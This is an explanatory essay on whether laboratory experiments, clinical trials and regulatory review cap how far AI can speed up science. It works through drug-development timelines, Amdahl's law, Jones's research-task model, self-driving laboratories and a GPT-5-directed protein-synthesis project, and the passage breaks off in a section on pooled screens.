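# Will clinical trials and physical experiments limit science done with AI?

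## The argument that experiments will hold AI back

Scientists do part of their research at a desk, where they read papers, form hypotheses, write code, design molecules and analyse data. The rest is physical work in laboratories, hospitals and workshops, where they grow cells, dose animals, treat patients and load metal until it cracks. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a large share of the desk work, in some fields better than specialists do, but it doesn't make cells divide faster. Many scientists conclude that physical work will now be the bottleneck, the step whose speed or capacity limits the whole process however fast the other steps become.

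Medicine is the usual example, because a new drug has to get through so many slow steps.

### One drug, from idea to approval

A drug project starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. Researchers check the target's role in the disease, then search for "hits", which are molecules that bind to the target and change what it does. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* (2025) describes the usual next step, in which chemists improve the best hits by repeatedly designing, making and testing variants. Each cycle is a serial round, which means chemists must finish it and learn from the results before they can design the next one.

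The best molecule becomes the candidate. The company first tests it in cells and animals to check for toxic effects and find a sensible dose, then asks a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) for permission to test it in people. Human trials have three stages. Phase I tests safety and dose, Phase II tests for early evidence of benefit, and Phase III is meant to confirm the benefit in large groups. *Trained Immunity* (2025) places the big decision just before Phase III, which the company commits to only after it has seen an effect in patients and settled the dose with regulators. If Phase III goes well, the company submits all its evidence to the regulator and waits for a ruling.

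| Stage | Typical time | Share of candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | |
| Preclinical testing (cells and animals) | 1 year | |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 92% |

The table combines several sources. The two laboratory rows come from an older estimate in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The times for the later stages cover 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The pass rates cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*. Multiplying those rates gives a candidate entering Phase I about a 6.7% chance of reaching the market.

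The rows add up to 16 years, with roughly two thirds of that after the first human dose. Other counts put an even larger share there. ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, estimates about 95 months for the clinical phase and 31 months for everything before it.

Testing in humans has also been getting longer. Clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers. The time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) adds that the idle time between trials grew by three months. So a fair amount of the ten years is spent waiting for volunteers and company decisions.

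### The premises

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, presented a model that it hoped would help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If that speed carried all the way to the pharmacy, a process of 10 to 15 years would take little more than one. It won't carry, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), because testing and approval become the limiting steps as soon as good molecules are easy to find. The geneticist Ran Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), makes the same case for biomedical research in general. Written out, the argument goes like this:

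1. Research that ends in a medicine, a material or a machine needs physical steps. Somebody has to grow, dose, build or measure something.
2. Those steps have minimum times.
3. AI shortens only the other steps: reading, reasoning, coding, design and analysis.
4. Therefore AI's effect on such research will be capped, or late.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute outside mathematics and computing. Premise 2 is true of some steps, but others are slow only by custom. Blekhman's list of slow steps includes breeding mouse colonies to the right genotype, which takes many months, but also the 12 to 18 months between applying for a grant and receiving it, ethics board approvals, and peer review. Biology sets the length of a mouse's gestation, but people could change the grant cycle. Blekhman asks institutions to do so, which is why his title includes the word "yet".

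The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which describes an AI that drafts text and analyzes data. The premise fits much less well if the AI also picks more informative experiments, runs the laboratory's robots, or invents a faster replacement for a slow measurement.

The conclusion combines two claims, that experiments will delay science done with AI and that they will cap how much of it can be done. A distillery that sells only twelve-year-old whisky can't reduce its latency, the calendar time one batch needs from start to finish, below twelve years. But it can raise its throughput, the number of batches it finishes per year. If it fills ten times as many casks each year from now on, then in twelve years it will start selling ten times as many bottles each year. The aging time delays this increase but doesn't cap it, whereas limited warehouse space would. In much of the public debate about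 AI and science, one side is talking about latency and the other about throughput.

### Amodei's five limits

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the best-known optimistic forecast, starts from the argument that experiments will hold AI back and accepts much of it. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, so he has a stake in the answer, but he previously worked in biology and neuroscience. He assumes "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct people and laboratory equipment through a computer.

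He borrows his method from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence gains nothing once something else has run short. He lists five such things:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware run at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists already have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist would be in much the same position, apart from perhaps getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
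- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the legal requirements on clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing outruns light, and computation needs some minimum of energy.

Amodei then argues that these limits are tight in the short run, but that over the years intelligence "routes around" all of them except the physical laws. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, build instruments that supply the missing data, or persuade some country to run trials with less paperwork. He is denying premise 3, because the AI he has in mind is a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods.

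From this Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speed-up, and a lasting tenfold rise in the rate of economic or technical progress is a reasonable threshold for calling AI's impact transformative. He bases the factor of ten on a guess that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks much more talent could raise their rate tenfold or more, for three reasons. The same few people keep making them, which suggests they depend more on skill than on luck or long searching. Many came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. And most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many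 at once.

He offers no measurements to support these claims and says he is guessing. The CRISPR example is suggestive, but many discoveries look overdue in hindsight, and nobody counts the ones that came as early as they could have.

Amodei stops at a tenfold speedup because experiments take time, and scientists have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which averages 100 to 200 years of progress per year. So his doubt is about the early years.

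For drugs, he estimates the delay at about one year from end to end, mainly because he expects drugs with large effects to need smaller trials. The forecast depends heavily on that number because he allows "a few tries" at each problem. Three tries of one year each would fit within his decade, but at today's ten years per try they would take 30 years.

In his more recent writing, Amodei gives more attention to the human constraints. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he says drugs usually take 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and warns that without reform it won't have the capacity to handle a flood of AI-designed drugs. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* reports that in August 2026 he called the promise that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and conceded that the companies had yet to deliver.

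### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories, accepts the optimists' premise for the sake of argument. He asks what would limit science if machines were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer.

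His answer is a "scarcity inversion", in which hypotheses, code and analysis become abundant and four other things become the scarce ones. The first is selection, which means deciding which questions deserve a test. The second is physical access to beam time, specimens and instruments. The third is validation, which means establishing which claims the evidence supports. The fourth is institutional choice, by which he means that an accountable body has to decide whether to act on a result.

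DeBardeleben compares this with mathematics, where physical experiments don't hold research back because a computer can do both the guessing and the checking. A public table for the degree–diameter problem lists the largest known networks of a certain kind in 126 categories. Between January and early October 2026, contributors replaced records in the table 192 times, across 80 of the categories. DeBardeleben does not credit AI with all of these changes, because the older entries in the log are incomplete.

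For contrast, DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations cut these to 40, the programme picks six to make, and the instrument schedule has room to test two. The numbers are invented, but researchers who share instruments will recognise the situation. The other four go untested because there are too few slots. A laboratory with three times the instruments could test all six, but if each test took five years, extra instruments would not shorten the wait. DeBardeleben's term "physical access" covers both scarce instruments and slow tests, which have different remedies.

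He also considers the objection that choosing questions and checking claims are mostly reasoning, so if AI makes reasoning abundant, those should become abundant too. He largely agrees, and defends only the narrower claim that inference can't supply a measurement nobody has made and that legitimate authority has to come from an institution. That seems right, but his claim is about *relative* scarcity. Experiments could be the scarcest thing in science and still be far more plentiful than ten years earlier, so the inversion alone doesn't show that progress will be slow.

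### Better drugs and faster trials are different things

Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) focuses on drug trials. It distinguishes a trial's chance of success, which depends on how good the drug is, from its speed, which depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, treat them and wait for an outcome. People tend to confuse the two. AI that designs better molecules improves the chance of success but may not make the trial any faster.

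Teslo is criticizing an exchange in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview with Amodei. She says Amodei predicted that trials will take a year. In the transcript, Patel supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Her criticism still applies to a view Amodei holds, because his essay puts the time for developing a whole drug at about a year.

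Her test case is osteoporosis, the thinning of bone in later life. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, whose bone loss closely resembles that of women after menopause. The model has high predictive validity, meaning that results in the rat match results in people. Osteoporosis drugs accordingly succeed in 83.7% of Phase III trials, against 57.8% across all diseases. Yet this has not been enough to draw many companies in, and only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. The outcome that matters to patients (the clinical endpoint) is avoiding a fracture, and fractures are rare, so a Phase III trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Accepting an earlier measurement, such as bone density, as a stand-in (a surrogate endpoint) would shorten trials even if the drugs were no better.

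Some early industry data follow the same pattern. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that, at small companies, drug programmes using AI passed Phase I 75% of the time in the latest three-year window, well above similar programmes without it. In Phase II they did about as well as their peers. Even so, development across the industry got slower. The AI programmes are still too few to move an industry average in either direction, so the slowdown supports Teslo less than it appears to.

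Teslo's two quantities are also connected. When a drug fails, its company loses what it spent on the trial, but patients may have to wait for another drug to go through the whole pipeline if the next attempt depends on lessons from the last. Teslo sees a similar loop in AI. Models need data from people to predict what happens in people, and those data come from trials that run at the present pace. Models might then improve only as fast as trials produce data.

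So the people in this dispute mostly agree that experiments are slow, but they disagree about three things that evidence could settle. The first is how long the delay will be, since Amodei's one year would lead to a very different decade than today's ten. The second is whether the rate of progress is still capped once the delay has passed, or whether the results of the parallel work start arriving. The third is how many rounds of experiments a project needs to run one after another. If each round takes three years, a problem that needs two rounds takes six years to solve, and one that needs ten takes 30.

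## How much one slow step limits the whole

If one part of a project speeds up and the rest doesn't, the project's new length is the shortened time for that part plus the unchanged time for the rest. This formula goes back to 1967, when the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. It is now a common starting point for estimating how much AI can speed up science.

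### Amdahl's law

Take a project that lasts T years. AI speeds up a fraction f of that time by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone. The faster part now takes fT/s years, and the rest still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old length by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, 4 in the laboratory and 8 in human trials and regulatory review (round numbers for illustration). If AI does the laboratory work ten times faster, the whole project takes 8.4 years, a 1.43-fold speed-up. If AI removes the laboratory work entirely, the project takes 8 years, a 1.5-fold speed-up that saves only about five more months. A tenfold speed-up of the whole project would mean finishing in 1.2 years. Even if the laboratory work took no time and the trials and review ran three times as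 fast, the project would still take 2.7 years.

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same formula to several fields. His rough guess is that reasoning and routine labour make up 90% of what slows pure mathematics, which would allow a speed-up of at most 10 times. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which would allow at most 1.4 times, because people would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators, set up factories and replace the world's fleets. He grants that these shares could change as AI improves. An increase matters more when the share is already high. Five more percentage points would raise aviation's limit only from about 1.4 to 1.5, but would double the limit for mathematics from 10 to 20.

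### More drugs after the same wait

Amdahl's law describes how long a single project takes. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, pairs it with a second rule from computing, which John Gustafson proposed in 1988. Under this rule, people with more processors can do more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner. For drugs, that means putting more candidates into trials.

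Suppose an industry puts 100 candidates a year into trials and, at the recent pass rate of 6.7%, gets 6.7 new drugs a year. Then AI removes the four laboratory years and supplies enough good candidates for 1,000 a year to enter trials, with the same pass rate. Approvals stay at 6.7 a year for the next eight years, because every drug approved in that time was already in trials when the change happened. After that, 67 drugs are approved each year. The total over the first ten years is 188 drugs instead of 67, or 2.8 times as many. Over twenty years it is 6.4 times as many, and the ratio keeps rising towards ten. Each drug now takes eight years instead of twelve, so latency has improved by a factor of 1.5, while throughput has improved by a factor of 10.

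If ten times as many trials start each year and each takes as long as before, ten times as many will be running at any moment. They will need ten times the patients, hospital sites, staff and money. If the supply of patients only doubles, approvals can only double too, however many candidates are waiting, unless trials get smaller or the candidates get better. This limit would be separate from the eight years.

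Ten times as many drugs may also bring less than ten times as much progress. Economists who model research usually include a penalty for duplication, since teams working in parallel often find the same thing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls this penalty the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. And projects can't run in parallel if each one depends on the results of the one before.

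### Jones's model of research tasks

The drug example has two blocks of work and no way to move money from one to the other. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model with many tasks and a budget that a laboratory can divide among them as it likes. Its central equation is:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

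- Z is the outcome researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer. The exponent φ (phi) sets whether further progress gets easier or harder as Z rises, and ζ (zeta) is a constant.
- r is the amount of each research task that gets done. People can do every task, and machines can do a share of them, γ (gamma).
- M, which enters through r, is the average productivity of machines at the tasks they do. "Machines" here means AI but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators.
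- θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. At θ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, and a very strong task makes up for a weak one. As θ falls, the weak tasks count for more, until at minus infinity only the weakest counts.

Jones mostly uses θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean, the same kind of average as in Amdahl's law. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) gave an example of how much slow tasks limit this average. If productivity starts at one on every task and then becomes infinite on half of them, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean only rises to two.

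In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it wherever it adds most to progress. About two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries goes on labour, so Jones often assumes that machines get one third. With that share, if every machine becomes infinitely productive, progress rises by a factor of 2.25.

That number is 1.5 multiplied by 1.5. The machine tasks accounted for a third of what was holding progress back, so removing them gives the first 1.5, as it did for the 12-year drug. The laboratory can also move the third of its money that it spent on machines to the human tasks, which raises their budget by half and gives the second 1.5.

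By the same reasoning, the result for θ = −1 is one divided by the square of the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI doesn't improve.

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | Share of today's spending on the other tasks | Limit on the rise in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half the machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All the machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All the machine tasks and 25% of the human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
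| All the machine tasks and 90% of the human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |
| Half the machine tasks and 90% of the human tasks | 7/30 | 18 times |

The first four limits are Jones's, and the last follows from his formula. His "machines" include all laboratory equipment, so the limits of 4 and 225 require centrifuges and accelerators to become infinitely productive along with the AI. The last limit is included because that requirement is odd. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the limit of 225 drops to 18, and automating every human task raises it only to 36. Jones warns that the large multiples are harder to reach when AI does only some of the machine tasks.

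The model also measures progress per dollar, and spending more doesn't always save time. The second factor of 1.5 came from moving money to the slow tasks. That can speed up pipetting if the laboratory can hire more technicians, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow its patients for three years. A field could get 2.25 times as much progress from each dollar while every project in it took as long as before.

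These are also only the immediate gains from better AI. Later gains are smaller if discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. Jones cites evidence that discoveries do get harder, both for economic growth and for computer chips.

What would a tenfold rise take? At θ = −1, Jones finds that AI must take over about half of the human research tasks before it becomes possible at all, however clever the AI is. At 60% of the human tasks, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as now, and at 80%, about 10 times. Jones applies this to Amodei's millions of AI geniuses in a data centre. If more than half of the human tasks can't happen inside a computer, the geniuses don't produce a tenfold rise. (He expects a second bottleneck of the same kind where the gains of separate fields combine into an economy.)

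In this model, then, the limit depends more on whether AI can also direct robots and technicians than on how intelligent it is.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

All these multiples depend on θ, and the evidence for θ is much less precise than they are.

Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study that he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a similar equation to hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a negative θ in every one, with a median of about −1. But the study looked at how people on a research team combine, and Jones assumes that people and machines combine in much the same way. A slow instrument and a weak co-author could hold a project back to quite different degrees.

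Jones also argues from history. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him his whole life, and a computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, yet cosmologists still struggle with dark matter. These examples suggest strong bottlenecks, but in his 2026 talk Jones conceded that it's hard to know how to measure the rate of progress in economics. Progress would also look flat if the remaining questions got harder while the tools got better, and the cause would then be φ, not θ.

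Other economists usually report a related number, the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. The conversion is θ = 1 − 1/σ, so Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. According to Tadepalli, models of AI-driven growth use elasticities between 0.5 and 0.67. He uses 0.61 in his own model of AI research, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

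In Jones's case, where all the machine tasks, a third of spending, become infinitely productive, the overall gain is limited to a factor of 1.5 at an elasticity of 0, about 2.8 at 0.61, and about 11 at 0.83. The same advance in AI could therefore be a modest help or enough to pass the tenfold threshold, depending on a parameter that economists mostly estimate from economy-wide data on capital and labour rather than from laboratories.

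Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power in AI research, where experiments are run on computers. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing power and researchers can replace each other, a firm should buy more computing power per researcher as computing gets cheaper relative to wages.

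Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace computing and there is no ceiling. When they instead counted how many experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Those experiments take more and more computing, because the models keep growing. We can't tell from the data which measure is right. The data are also rough, since Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every firm in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training.

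Biologists have the same disagreement. Some think better reasoning reduces the number of experiments, because researchers choose them well and try small versions first. Others think every serious idea eventually needs a full-size test. A θ of about −1 is a fair central guess for research with many physical steps, but none of these studies measured how AI and physical experiments combine in such research.

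### The novelty bottleneck

Liang also arrives at a tenfold limit, but the slow step in his argument is human judgement.

Liang treats a task as a long series of small decisions. Some are novel, meaning the AI can't predict what the user would want, so the user has to specify it. The user also has to check the AI's work and correct its mistakes. Liang assumes that the effort each of these jobs takes grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better AI therefore reduces the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. He applies this to science. If about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a chain of insights, each building on the last, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about tenfold. Liang notes that this fits Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in five to ten years.

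The fit is weak evidence, because both numbers are guesses. Liang doesn't measure the 90/10 split. At 80/20 the limit would be 5, and at 95/5 it would be 20. Liang also assumes that human effort grows proportionally, and acknowledges that deriving this is "essentially bookkeeping". His simulations rely on these assumptions, so they can't test them. He does compare the model with real data, which showed that programmers gained less than they believed, but most of it comes from coding tools of early to mid 2025 that are long out of date.

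Liang concedes later in the paper that an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of insights in a few days, even if each one has to wait for the last. This is a bigger problem for the tenfold figure, because the 10% that set the limit would shrink to 0.1%, and the limit would rise from 10 to 1,000. So the tenfold limit applies only as long as people supply the insights.

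Mathematics is a good place to test Liang's claim that extra copies of an AI don't help with insight, because it has no physical steps. Liang thought that AI might escape his limit there, since a computer can check a proof. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 published 372 groups of results, each of which had taken the equivalent of about three hours of thinking on average. OpenAI also announced a proof, produced with as many as 10,000 agents, that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time. DeBardeleben lists this as a claimed result. It is hard to reconcile with Liang's claim, although the number of agents doesn't show how much the parallel work contributed.

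Outside mathematics his argument holds up better. In August 2026, *ASI-Bench* compared 18 combinations of AI model and agent software on 60 research projects. When the agents had to choose their own methods and plan the work, the best combination scored 51.6, and no other scored above 50. Telling them which method to use helped much less than giving them step-by-step instructions, so their main weakness was in turning a method into a complete procedure. This limits what people can hand over to current AI, but the result doesn't establish a fixed limit at 10% of the work.

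Liang's model also leaves out physical work, so his tenfold limit doesn't measure how much experiments slow science. He says that laboratory experiments and clinical trials add their own delays, which may dominate in drug discovery.

### When a task disappears

Amdahl's law and Jones's formula both start from a fixed list of tasks, some of which AI may do faster, but in research a new method can sometimes remove a task altogether. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) discuss what economists call "inventions in the method of invention", which make research more efficient through better observation, analysis, communication or organisation. A recent example is proof checking, which used to require an expert to go through a proof line by line. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how languages such as Lean removed that bottleneck by letting a computer check each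 step.

Tadepalli's model partly includes this. Its list of tasks is fixed, but the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, which raises the ceiling on research. With his elasticity of 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling about sixfold. A limit calculated from today's share can therefore go out of date quickly. But Tadepalli is modelling AI research and deliberately leaves out the possibility that experiments hold it back, so his rising ceiling can't be applied to biology without more evidence.

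But new tools can also create new work. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers took over some central tasks and people still do a large share of the important ones. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, is the best-known case of AI almost eliminating a task. Working out one structure used to take an entire PhD, as Duraisamy notes, and AlphaFold does it in seconds. Jones thinks this hasn't sped up drug design very much, because many other steps come after it.

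The objection is right in principle, so none of these formulas can prove a permanent cap. But in the 12-year example, where AI has already removed all the laboratory work, a tenfold speed-up would still require new methods that remove 6.8 of the remaining 8 years. Replacing one measurement won't do that unless the measurement takes up most of that time.

New methods also tend to depend on the slow work they replace. Duraisamy estimates that the experiments behind AlphaFold's training data took perhaps 100,000 PhD-years. Similarly, before a quick blood test can replace three years of follow-up, researchers have to show that it predicts what happens to patients after three years. That takes three years unless an old trial kept the right samples.

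## Laboratory experiments, automated and run in parallel

Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a project as one block of time. In a wet lab, where scientists experiment on real cells, tissues and chemicals, that block includes two kinds of waiting. Scientists wait for people, deliveries and machines, and automation can remove most of this waiting. They also wait for biological processes, such as cells dividing and animals aging.

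### One round in a wet lab

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether switching off a certain gene makes human cancer cells resistant to a drug. One round of work looks roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | Rough time | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Plan the genetic change and the controls | Hours to days | Thinking |
| Order | Buy DNA and reagents | Days to weeks | Suppliers and shipping |
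| Build | Copy the DNA, join it into loops, put it into cells | Up to a week | Handling, plus bacterial growth |
| Grow | Let the altered cells multiply, then add the drug | Weeks | Cell division |
| Measure | Count or sequence the survivors | Hours to days | Instruments and queues |
| Analyse | Work out what the numbers mean | Hours to days | Thinking |

*Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay, is the source of the one-week figure for building. AI can cut the first and last steps to minutes. Robots can build and measure through the night, and a laboratory with a good stock of DNA parts can skip many deliveries.

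Growth is harder to speed up. McCarty notes that the gut bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes and human cells about once a day. A single altered cell becomes a million cells after 20 rounds of division, which take under seven hours in *E. coli* and 20 days in human cells. A salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles every 9.4 minutes and would reach a million cells in about three hours, so it could replace *E. coli* where biologists use bacteria only to copy DNA. But human cells altered to divide faster may no longer behave like the cells researchers wanted to study. Animal experiments can take even longer. A laboratory mouse lives two or three years, and a study of whether a drug makes mice live longer takes about that long, unless researchers can use some earlier measurement in place of lifespan.

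The time AI can save depends on how much of a project is spent waiting on biological processes. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2026) works through a 36-month project with 24 months of desk work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which are biological waiting. Speeding up the desk work 100 times and the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times shortens the project to 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. If biological waiting took nine of the 12 laboratory months, the same speedups would give a gain of only 3.8 times.

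The factor of 25 is a guess about future systems, taken from the upper cluster of published results. Seven of the eight biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted thought it too high for running experiments. Many of the published results also measure throughput. In one, an automated chemistry system with room for 16 samples ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist who needs half a day for each would take 344 days, so the reported speed-up was about 40 times. But if the machine ran round the clock with every slot full, each batch of 16 took about four and a half hours, roughly as long as the chemist's half-day. Such a system greatly helps a project that needs hundreds of unrelated experiments, but it helps much less when each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before.

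A protein-engineering project in the same review is a better guide to latency. Work that would normally take 6 to 12 months took six months, including shipping time. The researchers thought better planning could cut that to two months, and continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks.

People may still be needed to work out why an experiment fails. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project was failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket. Rodriques expects people to stay involved until robots can notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

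### How a self-driving laboratory chooses

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Most such laboratories use a method called Bayesian optimisation. Say the goal is the best recipe for a catalyst with four ingredients:

1. The robots test a first set of recipes spread across the possibilities.
2. The software fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, which gives every untested recipe a predicted result and a margin of uncertainty.
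3. It scores each recipe. A common score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which the recipe would beat the best so far, counting zero when it wouldn't. A recipe can score well because the model predicts a good result or because the model is very unsure about it.
4. The robots test the recipes with the best scores, and the software updates the model.

To choose a batch of recipes at once, the software can pick one, treat its predicted result as real, and then pick the next. Otherwise it might choose 20 near-copies of the same recipe.

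*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects measured gains, mostly from materials science and chemistry. It defines the acceleration factor as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the algorithm needs. The factor ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

The studies usually compared the algorithm with random sampling, which is not how chemists work. The few comparisons with people are more informative. In one, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the algorithm took ten. In another, 50 expert chemists competed with an algorithm on a reaction with ten adjustable settings. The chemists got 15% higher yields in the first five experiments, but the algorithm overtook them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of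 the chemists did. So the software seems to help most when there are too many settings for a person to keep in mind.

Some of the large factors are less impressive than they look. A laboratory that makes quantum dots (tiny light-emitting crystals) has a factor of 37.5 because four experiments chosen by an algorithm did better than 150 evenly spread ones, but the algorithm had already learned from those 150 when it chose the four.

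The factor also counts experiments rather than days. Suppose random sampling needs 600 tests, an algorithm needs 100, and each test takes a week. A laboratory with 600 slots can run all the random tests in one week, while an algorithm that picks one test at a time takes nearly two years. In batches of 20, it would take five weeks. Choosing tests well saves materials and money, but it saves time only if the laboratory lacks the room to run every test at once. Adesiji and colleagues observe that the algorithm's advantage peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting and then shrinks, because a laboratory that will test most of the possibilities anyway gains little from testing them in a good order.

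### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The best-documented case of a language model directing experiments is a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs an automated laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues set out to make protein more cheaply without living cells. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open *E. coli* mixed with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. It suits automation because nothing has to grow during the experiment.

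GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, designed experiments for plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each. Software rejected any design that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots mixed the ingredients, left most plates at 30°C for about 20 hours, and measured how brightly the product, a fluorescent protein, glowed. GPT-5 then read the results and designed the next round.

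Over six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes, 29,527 of them in six main rounds. The cheapest recipe made protein at $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. It also made 27% more protein per litre than the previous record-holder. Only two of the 480 plates in the main rounds had seriously flawed designs.

It's hard to say how much of this GPT-5 achieved. After the first round, people changed the stock solutions because results for the same recipe varied too much. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave GPT-5 web access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Performance then jumped, and nobody can tell which change caused it. Smith and colleagues also didn't have experts or an ordinary algorithm search for recipes as a comparison, so they measured how much the recipe improved, but not whether GPT-5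 sped up the research. They calculated the $698 from the earlier team's published results instead of testing the two recipes side by side. When they tried one of the new recipes on 12 other proteins, only six came out in amounts large enough to see on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people still had to improve protocols and handle reagents.

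The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, but the reaction itself took 20 hours, about 4% of each round. The rest of the time went to preparing ingredients, moving dozens of plates through shared machines, and checking results. More equipment and better automation could shorten all of these steps. If the experiment used human cells that need three weeks to grow, the same improvements could at most halve the length of each round.

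According to Smith and colleagues, a laboratory like this also spends more on reagents and plastic than on staff, so running ten times as many reactions means buying nearly ten times as much of these supplies. The price of DNA is one obstacle. According to McCarty, it fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents now, but has not fallen since 2020.

### Thousands of experiments in one dish

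Biologists can avoid much of that cost by running the experiments in the same container. In a pooled screen, they change a different gene in each cell, grow the cells together, and then use DNA labels to find out which changes mattered.

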